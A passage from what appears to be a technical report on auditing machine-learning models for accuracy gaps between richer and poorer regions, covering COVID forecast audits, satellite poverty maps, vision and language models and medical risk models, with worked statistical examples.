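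A p-value depends on both the number of regions and the strength of the correlation, so a correlation of −0.13 is highly significant here, while one of −0.63 in Bangladesh is not. Erfani and Frias-Martinez warn against confusing significance with strength, and they class every correlation below 0.3 as weak. But they also use the p-value to decide whether the models are fair, and their abstract reports a systematic bias. An audit of 3,036 counties will find almost any model unfair by that standard, because even very weak correlations are significant with that many regions.

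Rural counties may also account for part of the link with income. Rurality has the strongest correlation with error, and rural counties tend to be poorer. The auditor can remove its influence with a partial correlation:

partial r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between income and error, r₂ between income and rurality, and r₃ between rurality and error. The audit does not report r₂. If r₂ were −0.4, the partial correlation between income and error would be only −0.05, and if r₂ were −0.6, the partial correlation would be zero.

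Rural counties may have larger percentage errors simply because they have fewer people. If a county expects 4 cases in a day, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 2, or 50%, even with the best possible forecast. In a county that expects 400 cases, the typical difference is about 20, or 5%. Percentage error therefore makes forecasts look worse in small places.

Neighbouring counties tend to resemble each other, but the p-value is calculated as if they were independent. The largest errors were in the eastern Great Plains and Appalachia, where whole groups of poor or rural counties share an economy, a health system and often an outbreak. Suppose an audit covers 100 counties in 10 states, and all the counties in a state have the same income and the same error. A correlation of 0.3 would appear to have a p-value of 0.002, but there are only ten distinct data points, so the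 correct p-value is about 0.4. The real counties are not that similar. The correlation of −0.13 would remain significant if the 3,036 counties carried as much information as at least 230 or so independent ones.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 50 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them in its official communications. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 of the hub's models in 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. It tests whether accuracy is linked to race, ethnicity and urbanisation, but does not test income. It is still useful here because it uses regression to separate the influence of several characteristics.

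The Hub's forecasts give case numbers at several probability levels, so the team scored them with the pinball loss, which weights each error by the probability level and by whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of at most 100 cases. If there are 120, the penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18, but if there are 80 it is only 0.1 × 20 = 2. The team averaged the penalty over seven probability levels and divided it by the county's population. The regression compared counties, controlling for health conditions, the share of older residents, the state, the type of model, the phase of the pandemic and how far ahead the forecast was made.

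Errors were 6.5% higher in small towns and rural counties than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized cities. These figures are for the square root of the loss, so the gap in the loss itself is roughly twice as large. The rural gap was 13.3% for forecasts one week ahead and 2.0% for forecasts four weeks ahead. The rural gap reversed in two of the seven phases of the pandemic.

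The paper reports that errors rose by 21.6% for every 1% increase in a county's Hispanic population. This cannot be right, because an increase of 10 percentage points would then make the error seven times as large. The coefficient makes sense if the regression used population shares from 0 to 1. The error would then be 21.6% higher in an entirely Hispanic county than in an entirely White one, and an increase of 10 points would raise it by about 2%.

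The standard errors are also too small. The regression treats 1.5 million forecasts as independent, but they come from only 3,067 counties, about 500 forecasts per county. In the worst case, where all of a county's forecasts carry the same information, the standard errors should be about 22 times larger. The rural gap would then be about 2.7 standard errors instead of 60, which is still significant, but the gap for small and medium-sized cities would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant.

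The audit also casts some doubt on an explanation for the earlier result. Erfani and Frias-Martinez suggest that smartphone data miss poorer, older and rural people, which makes predictions for them less accurate. Both of their models used such data, so they could not compare them with models that did not. Among the Hub's models, the rural gap was 5.8% for those that used movement data and 8.8% for those that did not. The two groups of models may differ in other ways, but if the explanation were right, we would expect the larger gap among the models that used movement data.

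### Language models and richer countries

Researchers have also begun to use language models to estimate public opinion, and the correlations between accuracy and national wealth there are stronger than in the county audits. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict what share of their fellow citizens people believe would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and compared the predictions with surveys in 125 countries. All four models had smaller errors in countries with higher GDP per head, which explained between 11% and 27% of the variation in error. The correlation was strongest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at −0.52 (95% interval about −0.64 to −0.38).

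The researchers attribute the gradient to training data that under-represent poorer and less connected countries. But when they gave the models a full set of national statistics with the wrong country names, accuracy hardly changed, so the predictions do not seem to have depended on information about particular countries learned in training.

Gemini's gradient may have a simpler cause. On average, people underestimated their fellow citizens' willingness by 29 percentage points, and by more in parts of West Africa and South Asia. Gemini predicted an average gap of only 14 points, and its predictions were almost unrelated to the real gaps. A model that predicts a similar, modest gap everywhere will make its largest errors where the real gap is largest, whatever its training data contained. The errors also fell as internet use rose, with a correlation of −0.49 for Gemini. Richer countries usually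 have more internet users, so these separate correlations cannot distinguish the effect of wealth from that of internet use.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well nine open-weight models predicted the answers of groups of people in 59 countries to 160 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Most kinds of model were significantly more accurate in countries with a higher GDP per head. Accuracy also rose with internet use, innovation and quality of government. The team tested 135 correlations between the models' accuracy and 15 national characteristics, of which about seven would be significant by chance alone. They used a correction that limits the share of false positives and describe the correlations as diagnostic, not causal.

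The study also shows that a correlation is a poor measure of inequality, because it can become stronger even as the gaps between countries shrink. For one of the models, ChatGLM3-6B, the standard deviation of accuracy across countries was 2.9% of the average. Giving the model each group's answers to related questions reduced this to about 2.1%, but the correlations between accuracy and national characteristics became stronger.

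### From regions to people

A correlation across regions does not show how well a model works for rich and poor people. In this invented example, four-fifths of households in the rich region are well off, against one-fifth in the poor region:

| Region | Accuracy for well-off households | Accuracy for poor households | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Poor | 70% | 80% | 78% |

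The model is more accurate in the rich region, but within each region it is more accurate for poor households. An official who saw only the last column might conclude that the model is less accurate for poor households. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. Researchers can avoid it by using data on individuals, as in the Finnish mortality study, which directly compared people with small and large pensions.

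*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also found that a language model can reproduce differences between countries while predicting almost nothing about who holds which view within them. Silicon sampling means asking a language model to answer a survey in place of real respondents. Across 42 questions from the European Social Survey, the average correlation between the model's answers and those of real people within the same country was 0.027. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and political position typically reached 0.21. For the question about how people felt about their household income, the correlation was 0.47 for the regression and −0.15 for the model.

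### Regression on regional accuracy

Meta-regression deals with some of these problems. Medical researchers developed it to explain why studies of the same treatment give different results, and an auditor can treat each region as a study:

accuracy = a + b × wealth + regional difference + sampling noise

The slope b is the wealth gradient. The regional difference is whatever makes the model work better or worse in a region apart from its wealth. The auditor fits the line as follows:

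1. Compute each region's accuracy and its standard error.
2. Estimate how much the true accuracies vary around the line, by subtracting the variation that sampling noise would produce from the observed variation.
3. Give each region a weight of 1 ÷ (squared standard error + variance of the true accuracies around the line).
4. Choose a and b to minimise the weighted sum of squared distances from the line.
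5. Report b with its interval, as a change in accuracy between a poor and a rich region.

For Bangladesh, the auditor can use the divisions' wealth ranks. The AUROCs vary less around the line than noise alone would usually produce, so the estimate in the second step is zero. The AUROC then falls by about 0.0065 for each step up the wealth ranking, or 0.046 from the poorest division to the richest. The interval for the total change runs from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.05, and the p-value is about 0.36.

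Using wealth scores instead of ranks would change the slope but could not make it significant. A single characteristic has to reduce Cochran's Q by at least 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, and Q for the eight divisions is only 2.7, so no characteristic of the divisions could pass this test. The ordinary test of the −0.75 correlation gives a lower p-value because it estimates the noise from how closely the eight points follow the line, while meta-regression uses the larger noise implied by the number of deaths.

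With more regions, the auditor can add other characteristics to the regression, such as population density, the base rate or the number of training cases. The slope for wealth then measures how accuracy varies with wealth among regions that are alike in those respects. Adding an indicator for each state, as Abrar and colleagues did, limits the comparison to counties in the same state and so removes the effect of anything the whole state shares. The auditor still has to allow for repeated forecasts and for neighbouring counties that resemble each other. One simple way is to average each county's forecasts into a single row and compute the standard errors by resampling whole states.

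Controlling for more characteristics can hide a real disparity. If poor counties have fewer smartphones, and the missing data make forecasts there less accurate, then controlling for smartphone ownership will make the wealth gradient disappear, even though people in those counties still get worse forecasts. An auditor who wants to know whether poor regions are worse served should report the gradient without such controls, and use the controlled version only to look for causes.

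A common rule of thumb in medical meta-analysis calls for at least ten studies for each characteristic tested, so eight divisions are too few to test even wealth alone. Fahim and colleagues suggest extending their work to several countries at different stages of development. Eleven countries with eight regions each would give 88 regions, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3 if the regions were independent. The auditor would have to measure wealth on a scale comparable across countries, such as the International Wealth Index, and allow each country its own average accuracy. Otherwise, differences between countries in survey quality or causes of death could look like a wealth gradient.

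## Urban and rural accuracy in satellite poverty maps

Satellite poverty maps estimate wealth in places that surveyors have not visited. Audits of these maps have mostly compared urban areas with rural ones. Towns are richer than villages in most countries, and the two are easy to tell apart in satellite images. A map can therefore look accurate nationally by separating towns from villages, but be of little use to a programme looking for the poorest neighbourhoods in a city or the poorest villages in a district.

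### How a poverty map is made

1. Take the average wealth of each place that a survey has covered, such as a DHS cluster.
2. Turn the satellite image of every place in the country, surveyed or not, into a list of numerical features.
3. Fit a regression that predicts wealth from the features in the surveyed places.
4. Apply the regression to the features of all the other places.

Researchers don't have to specify what the computer should look for in the images. Aiken and colleagues used a public set of about 4,000 features, each measuring how strongly a small random pattern appears in an image. They combined these features using ridge regression, which keeps the weights small so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns. Chi and colleagues started with a neural network trained to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion Instagram photos. They condensed its output into 100 numbers per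 image and added 12 other features, such as road density and the number of mobile phone masts.

The regression is needed most where surveys are sparse. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Poverty Mapping*, a review of the field, that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is worst.

### Why telling town from country looks like accuracy

Mapmakers usually report R-squared and often treat a high value as proof of quality, according to a World Bank blog post. But part of the variation a map explains is simply the gap between urban and rural areas.

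Suppose 40% of a country's areas are urban. Rural areas have an average wealth score of 0 and urban areas 2, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The national average is 0.8. The variance of wealth, which is the average squared distance from the national average, has two parts:

- The between-group part comes from the gap between town and country. Rural areas average 0.8 below the national figure and urban areas 1.2 above it, so this part is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96.
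- The within-group part comes from differences among rural areas and among urban areas. It is 1² = 1.

A map that gives every urban area a score of 2 and every rural area a score of 0 explains 0.96 of the total wealth variance of 1.96, or 49%, and its correlation with true wealth is 0.70. It explains none of the variance within urban or rural areas, because every area in a group gets the same score. If only 10% of areas were urban, the same map would explain 26% of the total variance.

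Correlations and R-squared are lower where wealth varies less, so a drop in accuracy within urban and rural areas does not prove that a map only distinguishes towns from the countryside. If a map had random errors of the same typical size everywhere, about 1.05 points, its correlation with true wealth in the same country would be 0.80 nationally and 0.69 within each group. An auditor should expect some drop and check how large it is.

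### Ten countries

Aiken and colleagues measured the drop in seven countries with DHS data (Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines) and in India, Mexico and the United States. In each country they trained a map on a random 75% of the areas and tested it on the other 25%. They repeated this 100 times with new random splits, and the figures below are averages.

| Test areas | Rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, lowest to highest country |
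|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 |
| Urban areas only | 0.51–0.74 |
| Rural areas only | 0.40–0.82 |

In all ten countries, the correlation within urban areas, rural areas or both was more than 0.09 lower than the national correlation. The maps ranked urban areas more accurately in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and rural areas more accurately in the other seven.

The team also trained a model on the same images to predict only whether an area was urban. In Indonesia, ranking areas by that prediction gave a correlation with wealth of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the poverty map. In Honduras the figures were 0.75 and 0.82. In the United States, where many urban areas are poor, they were 0.24 and 0.71.

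The published results also allow a comparison with a baseline that predicts each area's wealth as the average for its group, urban or rural. The last column below is the share of the baseline's squared error that the map removes. These shares are approximate because they use rounded averages.

| Country | Variation the map explains | Variation between urban and rural areas | Share of the remaining variation the map explains |
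|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 70% | 59% | 26% |
| Peru | 69% | 59% | 24% |
| Honduras | 66% | 58% | 20% |
| Mexico | 66% | 26% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 65% | 32% | 48% |
| Indonesia | 58% | 52% | 13% |
| Kenya | 58% | 35% | 36% |
| India | 52% | 12% | 45% |
| United States | 49% | 8% | 45% |
| Philippines | 47% | 28% | 26% |

The Honduran and Mexican maps have the same R-squared, but after accounting for urban status, the Mexican map explains more than half of the remaining wealth differences and the Honduran map only a fifth. Indonesia's map predicts wealth little better than urban status alone does. The US map ranks ninth of the ten by R-squared but is among the better ones at predicting wealth differences within urban and rural areas.

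### A simulated aid programme

Aiken and colleagues then simulated an aid programme that uses the map to choose the poorest 20% of areas. In the nationwide version, between 54% and 71% of the chosen areas were really among the poorest fifth, depending on the country, compared with 20% if areas were chosen at random. The range was 46% to 65% when the programme covered only urban areas and 38% to 73% when it covered only rural areas. Programmes limited to urban or rural areas are fairly common, and a ministry that judged the map by its national accuracy would often overestimate how well it would work for them.

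They also compared the rural share of the chosen areas with the share that would have been chosen on surveyed wealth.

| Country | Rural share of all areas | Rural share of the poorest fifth, by survey | Rural share of the areas the map chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 30.1% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 56.2% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 94.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 57.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
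| Kenya | 61.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 56.1% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Peru | 38.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 64.0% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 41.8% | 50.0% | 52.1% |

Rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less than their share in eight countries, and 2 to 3 points more in the Philippines and the United States.

These shifts are small compared with the map's other errors. Between 29% and 46% of the chosen areas were not in the poorest fifth, and most of those errors must have replaced one rural area with another. But a shift of a few percentage points can matter a lot to a small group. Urban areas in the Philippines should have received 9.7% of the places but received 6.4%, so they lost a third of their aid.

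### Separating ordinary error from errors in reading images

Any inaccurate measure of wealth, satellite-based or not, would shift aid between urban and rural areas. In Peru, 39% of all areas are rural, but 97% of the poorest fifth are. If the measure were pure noise, a programme targeting the poorest fifth would choose areas at random, and about 39% of them would be rural. Milder noise would move the rural share part of the way from 97% towards 39%, because many urban areas could be selected by mistake and very few could be wrongly left out.

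Aiken and colleagues built a baseline by adding random noise to each area's surveyed wealth, with a typical size that matched the map's own errors, and then simulated the aid programme with the noisy data. In most countries both the noisy data and the satellite map ranked rural areas as richer than they were, and the noisy data usually did so more strongly. The rural shortfall in those countries is therefore about as large as ordinary error would produce, or smaller.

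In the Philippines and the United States, the noisy data shifted aid away from rural areas, as the argument implies, while the satellite map shifted it towards them. Random error can't explain the shift towards rural areas, so it must come from how the model processes images.

### Two causes that work against each other

In all ten countries, the maps overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban ones. One cause is that all imprecise regressions pull estimates towards the average. A poor village whose wealth is overestimated may be placed above the cut-off for aid and lose it.

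The other cause is that the model estimates wealth from signs of urbanisation. If dense buildings and roads usually go with wealth, the model will give a high wealth score to a poor city neighbourhood that has both. A village that is less poor then takes that neighbourhood's place among the areas ranked poorest.

Aiken and colleagues think the pull towards the average dominates in most countries, while the reliance on urbanisation dominates in the Philippines and the United States. They looked for evidence by comparing the 100 random splits. If the pull towards the average matters, rural areas should lose more aid in the splits where the predictions are more bunched together. The correlation had the expected sign in all ten countries, but it was weak everywhere except Kenya (−0.31). If reliance on urbanisation matters, rural areas should gain aid in the splits where predicted wealth looks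 more like predicted urban status. That correlation was 0.47 in the United States, 0.19 in the Philippines and close to zero in the other eight countries. With 100 splits, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 in either direction could easily be chance.

The team also suggests that the satellite map favours rural areas in countries where wealth and urbanisation are only weakly related. This fits the United States, where the rank correlation between them is 0.28, but it doesn't fit the other three countries well. The correlation is 0.53 in the Philippines, 0.51 in Mexico and 0.30 in India, and rural areas lost aid in both Mexico and India. India may be a special case, since nearly all of its poorest areas are rural and urban areas had almost no aid to lose. But an auditor could not have predicted the Philippine result from the correlation alone.

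### Two corrections, and why they need urban labels

Mean recalibration adds one number to all urban predictions and another to all rural predictions, so that each group's average matches its surveyed average in the training data. This corrects the tendency of the predicted urban and rural averages to be too close together. It improved R-squared by at most 0.02 and often brought the rural share of aid closer to the correct share.

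However, it always moves aid towards rural areas, because it widens the predicted gap between urban and rural areas. In the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas were already allocated too much, it could make the imbalance worse. In Mexico, it created an excess of rural aid.

The other correction sets a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose 60% of areas are rural, and the training data show that 32% of rural areas and 2% of urban ones belong to the poorest fifth. The programme then chooses the 32% of rural areas and the 2% of urban areas with the lowest predicted wealth. This brought the rural share of the chosen areas close to the correct share in all ten countries, which is almost guaranteed when training and test areas are random samples of the same country. It doesn't help identify the poorest areas within each group.

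Both corrections require the ministry to know whether each area is urban or rural, even where there is no survey. The team therefore repeated the tests with urban status predicted from the images. Separate cut-offs no longer improved the allocation, and mean recalibration made no significant difference in most countries.

Suppose the correction subtracts 0.3 from rural predictions and adds 0.3 to urban ones. A village has a true score of −1.0, but the map gives it −0.3 because it has a large market and a good road. If the village is correctly labeled rural, the correction lowers the estimate to −0.6, closer to the true score. But a model that assigns labels from the same image may well classify the village as urban, and then the correction raises the estimate to 0. The market and road that inflated the original estimate also cause the wrong label, so the correction adds to the original error.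 Census boundaries or a global map of settlements could supply the labels instead, although Aiken and colleagues did not test whether those are accurate enough.

### Accuracy in places without surveys

Random splits test a map in areas that often lie near surveyed ones. Other studies have tried harder cases.

Chi and colleagues report that much of their global map's accuracy comes from separating urban from rural places, but they find that it also detects differences in wealth within each. In Kenya they compared it with a survey of 5,703 households by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The map's estimates were related to surveyed poverty even within small rural villages. Mobile phone data seem to help, since five of the map's ten most important features describe connectivity, and a version that used only satellite images did worse.

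Accuracy also depends on the size of the areas. In Nigeria, the map explained 71% of the variation in wealth across local government areas, but only 50% across single grid squares. In Togo, it explained 84% across cantons and 76% across single squares. Averaging neighbouring squares partly cancels out their errors, so a programme that chooses individual squares should not rely on the accuracy figure for larger areas.

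Chi and colleagues argue that the map would direct aid to the poor better than recent surveys can. Their simulations of a programme for the poorest quarter of the population support this only in part:

| Method | Targeting accuracy in Togo | Targeting accuracy in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Map, by 2.4 km square | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DHS survey, by large unit (prefecture or state) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DHS survey, by small unit (canton or ward), with gaps filled from the nearest surveyed unit | 0.76 | 0.83 |

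The map was more accurate than the survey when the survey's units were large. But in both countries, a crude rule that gave each unsurveyed canton or ward the wealth of its nearest surveyed neighbour was more accurate than the map. Both governments still used the map for cash transfers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The map's advantage is clearest in countries that have no recent survey.

Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied where poverty maps of East Africa are least accurate. When predicting for areas without surveys, the models overestimated living standards in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They tended to underestimate them in richer, more urban places with more varied economies. Spatial methods, which take account of location and can let the relationship between features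 and wealth vary by area, improved overall accuracy but helped only marginally in the places with the worst predictions. Ru and colleagues conclude that the models need more representative training data and better satellite signals of rural poverty.

These errors are in the same direction as those in the ten-country study, where estimates were pulled towards the average. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) also found that a satellite model overestimated the wealth of poorer districts and underestimated that of richer ones, and tested ways to correct this. If a map squeezes all its estimates towards the average by the same proportion, a programme for the poorest 20% would still choose the same places, because the order of the areas doesn't change. But a programme for everyone below a fixed poverty line would miss many poor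 areas, because their estimates would be above the line.

### Poor neighbourhoods in Sri Lankan towns

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) audits a poverty map of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units. The map combined satellite data with phone records from 2013, and the team compared it with an asset index from the 2012 census. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 nationally, 0.76 within rural areas and 0.52 within urban areas.

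Part of the reason may be how the team trained the model. It learned to recognise units below a fixed point on the asset index, and all 1,925 units below that point were rural, so the training data contained no examples of poor urban neighbourhoods. Urban units also differ less from each other on the index, which lowers the correlation. An index of household assets may also be a poor guide to poverty in cities, where a family can own a television and still struggle to pay the rent. Algama and colleagues warn that the absence of poor urban units on their index does not mean there is no urban poverty.

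The team then left out each of the nine provinces in turn, trained the model on the other eight and used it to identify the poorest quarter of units in the missing province. It found 94% of them in Western Province, the richest part of the country, but only 46% in Northern Province, where the civil war was fought. Random selection would have found 25%. The team could not determine why accuracy differed. Possible reasons include phone coverage, livelihoods and the legacy of the conflict. Units may also be easier to rank in a province that contains both a large city and many villages.

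The model combining satellite and phone data found, on average, 86% of the 25 poorest districts on the asset index, compared with 69% for satellite data alone and 67% for phone data alone. These figures measure agreement with the index rather than with poverty itself. The team found that the index's 25 poorest districts included only 17 of the 25 poorest by official estimates of consumption poverty, so a model that matched the index perfectly would still miss eight.

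The map was also somewhat less accurate in units that were much poorer or richer than their neighbours. Errors were 10.8% larger in the third of units that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Adding inputs that showed how each unit's satellite data differed from its neighbours' had almost no effect.

### Newer satellite models

Image models have improved considerably since Aiken and colleagues' study, but they still have difficulty detecting differences within cities. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) compared three recent models that turn satellite images into features, using neighbourhoods in six US metropolitan areas. AlphaEarth explained 44% of the variation in household income, Prithvi 31% and Clay 21%. AlphaEarth explained 69% of the variation in obesity, so its features do carry information about neighbourhoods,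 but less about income. The six areas were tested together, so some of the 44% may come from differences between cities.

In *A Two-Stage Approach to Improve Poverty Mapping Spatial Resolution*, Salas, Zea-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reached an R-squared of 0.683 on a grid of 469-metre squares. Their grid is much finer than Chi and colleagues', but the Honduran and Mexican maps show that a single national figure gives little information about accuracy within towns or villages.

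Changes in wealth over time are harder still to predict, because a town's residents can get richer or poorer while it remains a town. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) tested how well models predict ten-year changes in wealth in Malawi and Mozambique. Older models often did little better than chance. The new model, Tempov, had an average predictive power of 69% in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique.

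### When to send a surveyor

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) asked how far a ministry could trust an accurate map when deciding about a single neighbourhood. Their model, trained on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, explained 75% of the variation in the International Wealth Index, one of the highest figures for such maps. But the typical 90% interval around an estimate was 28.7 points wide on the index's 100-point scale. For the average neighbourhood, the interval runs from about 18, where homes have few durable goods, to about 47, where homes have a television and a refrigerator.

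With a poverty line at 20 points, the map's single best estimates placed 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. To reduce these errors, the team let the model decline to answer:

1. The model gives a range for each neighbourhood instead of one figure.
2. The team compares the ranges with surveyed wealth in neighbourhoods that the model has not seen.
3. It adjusts the ranges until at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods, and at most 5% of the others, end up on the wrong side of the line.
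4. The model classifies a neighbourhood only if its whole range lies on one side of the line. Otherwise it marks it as indeterminate.

The model could then classify 69% of neighbourhoods. A simulated aid programme for the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods paid those that were clearly poor, excluded those that were clearly not and sent surveyors to the rest. Across 17 countries, this gave each eligible neighbourhood more money on average than paying everyone or surveying everyone, even though the model had no training data from the country in question. Most direct payments went to poor rural areas. Surveyors went mainly to towns, the edges of cities and some rural pockets, where the images were hardest to interpret.

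The 5% limit on wrongful exclusions holds for poor neighbourhoods as a whole, not for each group of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 poor neighbourhoods, 100 of them urban. The programme may wrongly exclude 50, and if all 50 are urban, half of the poor urban neighbourhoods get nothing even though the programme meets its target. This is a real risk because the neighbourhoods that the method denies aid without a survey are mostly in dense city centres. Pettersson and colleagues suggest that separate limits for such groups would probably solve the problem, but they have not tested this. Separate urban and rural limits would also require a reliable record of which neighbourhoods are urban, as Aiken and colleagues' corrections did.

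## Why accuracy differs between richer and poorer regions

An accuracy gap between a rich and a poor region that is too large to be noise has five likely causes. The model may have been trained on few examples from the poor region, its inputs there may be incomplete, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, the outcome may be harder to predict, or the same inputs may mean something different there. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, if a ministry's death records are wrong, paying for more training data will help little.

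### Few examples from the poor region

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples. A region that supplies 2% of the examples contributes roughly 2% of that total, so mistakes there barely affect the result. This lowers accuracy in the region only if it differs from the others. If kitchens looked the same everywhere, a model could learn to recognise kitchens in Malawi from photographs taken in Canada.

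Image models learn mostly from photographs on the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer each image's country from its English caption, covering 20 everyday subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. Of the images they could assign to a country, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from African countries and 1.8% from South American countries. A country's share of the images correlated with its GDP at 0.82, although total GDP reflects population as well as wealth. The language of the captions also matters, since South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions.

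*Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models recognise rooms equally well in rich and poor homes. The photographs, about 1,200 from 54 countries, came from Dollar Street, a website that shows how families live at different incomes. The families' monthly incomes ranged from $27 to $14,753. Six older classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), were all less accurate for poorer families. All six also did worse on these photographs than on standard test images. ResNet-50, for instance, named 33% of the rooms correctly, against 55% on its usual test.

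The team then tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, on the same photos and on about 1,000 photos from the rental site Airbnb. The table groups countries by Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Photographs | Low HDI | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family homes on Dollar Street | 43% | 56% | 79% | 91% |
| Homes for rent on Airbnb | 79% | 80% | 81% | 82% |

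The trend in the second row is not statistically significant. Airbnb photographs are advertisements, and a holiday flat in a poor country may look much like one in a rich country. GPT-4V's accuracy gap therefore seems to depend more on what a home looks like than on which country it is in. On Dollar Street, a country's HDI no longer predicted GPT-4V's accuracy once the team accounted for family income.

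Some of the gap may also come from cautious answers. GPT-4V gave vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" for 37% of the Dollar Street photographs from low-HDI countries, against 5% from very high-HDI ones. Greene and colleagues call for more representative training data, but they acknowledge that the shortage of images from poor countries does not fully explain their results within the United States, where GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. They also did not vary the training data, so their results are consistent with unrepresentative data causing the gap but do not prove it.

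Newer vision models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's model was 23% less accurate for low-income homes on Dollar Street than for the highest-income ones. The difference between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from over 17% for the previous model, DINOv2. *DINOv2* (2023) had reported that difference as 25.7%, so the two teams must have scored the test differently. *STAMP* (2026) compares many image models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models that handled unfamiliar images better were more accurate for every income group, but the gains were largest for higher-income homes.

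Language models show a similar pattern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. It also notes that models recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately.

An auditor can use a learning curve to test whether a model is less accurate in a poor region because it had too few examples from there. They retrain the model with more and more cases from the region and measure accuracy on a fixed set of test cases from the same region. If accuracy climbs, the model lacked examples. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a related design for models that diagnose lung disease and allergies. The researchers trained on 140 patients each time but varied the share with low socio-economic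 status from 50% down to 12.5%, and repeated this 1,000 times. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of the mix from the effect of the amount of data. The test set had 58 patients, half of them of low status, so it could reveal only a large gap.

### Incomplete inputs

People who seldom see a doctor have sparse medical records. When an input is missing, developers usually fill in an average or let the model treat the blank as its own category. Either way, the model has less information about that person.

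Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota looked for this effect in two models that predict which children with persistent asthma will have an attack within a year. They measured each family's socio-economic status by its home's value, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their main accuracy measure was the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of attacks the model misses and the share of attack-free children it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 50%.

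One model had a balanced error rate of 53% for children in the lowest quarter of the housing index and 39% for the others, a ratio of 1.35. The other model's ratio was 1.25. Poorer children also had less complete records. Among the children used for training, 41% of the lowest-status group had no asthma severity recorded, compared with 24% of the rest.

The error gap depends on very few children. Only 15 children in the test set were in the lowest-status group, and 8 of them had an attack. The first model identified 3 of the 8. If it had identified 5, its balanced error rate for this group would have been 40%, almost the same as for the other children. The gap in missing records is better supported. Across the training and test sets combined, 46% of the lowest-status group lacked a severity record, compared with 24% of the others, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

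The study also does not show that missing records caused the errors. Severity was not among the first model's five inputs, which included previous attacks and medication. Patients with no severity record may still have sparse records overall. Other models show no such gap. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports that classifiers for childhood obesity did slightly better for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than for patients overall.

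An auditor can test for this cause by deleting inputs from the rich region's test cases to match the pattern of missing inputs in the poor region. If accuracy falls to the poor region's level, missing inputs could account for the gap. The test is imperfect because records are seldom missing at random, and a child who has never seen a doctor may differ in other ways from one whose records the auditor deleted.

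### Wrong or missing outcomes

Records of outcomes are often worst in poor regions. Families may not register a death, and a clinic without tests cannot confirm a disease. These gaps can make a model look more or less accurate than it is.

Suppose 500 of a region's 10,000 children die. A model flags 1,000 children as high-risk, and 300 of the deaths are among them, so its true sensitivity is 60%. The register records only half of the deaths, but which half can vary:

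| Deaths missing from the register | Recorded deaths among flagged children | Recorded deaths among other children | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| A random half | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Mostly those of flagged children | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Mostly those of other children | 200 | 50 | 80% |

The third row could occur if the model correctly flags remote families, who are also the least likely to register a death. The fourth could occur if the model flags children with long clinic files, because the clinic also records their deaths. In all three cases with missing deaths, a model that correctly predicts 500 deaths seems to predict twice as many as occur, so an official who halved its predicted risks to match the register would make its predictions less accurate.

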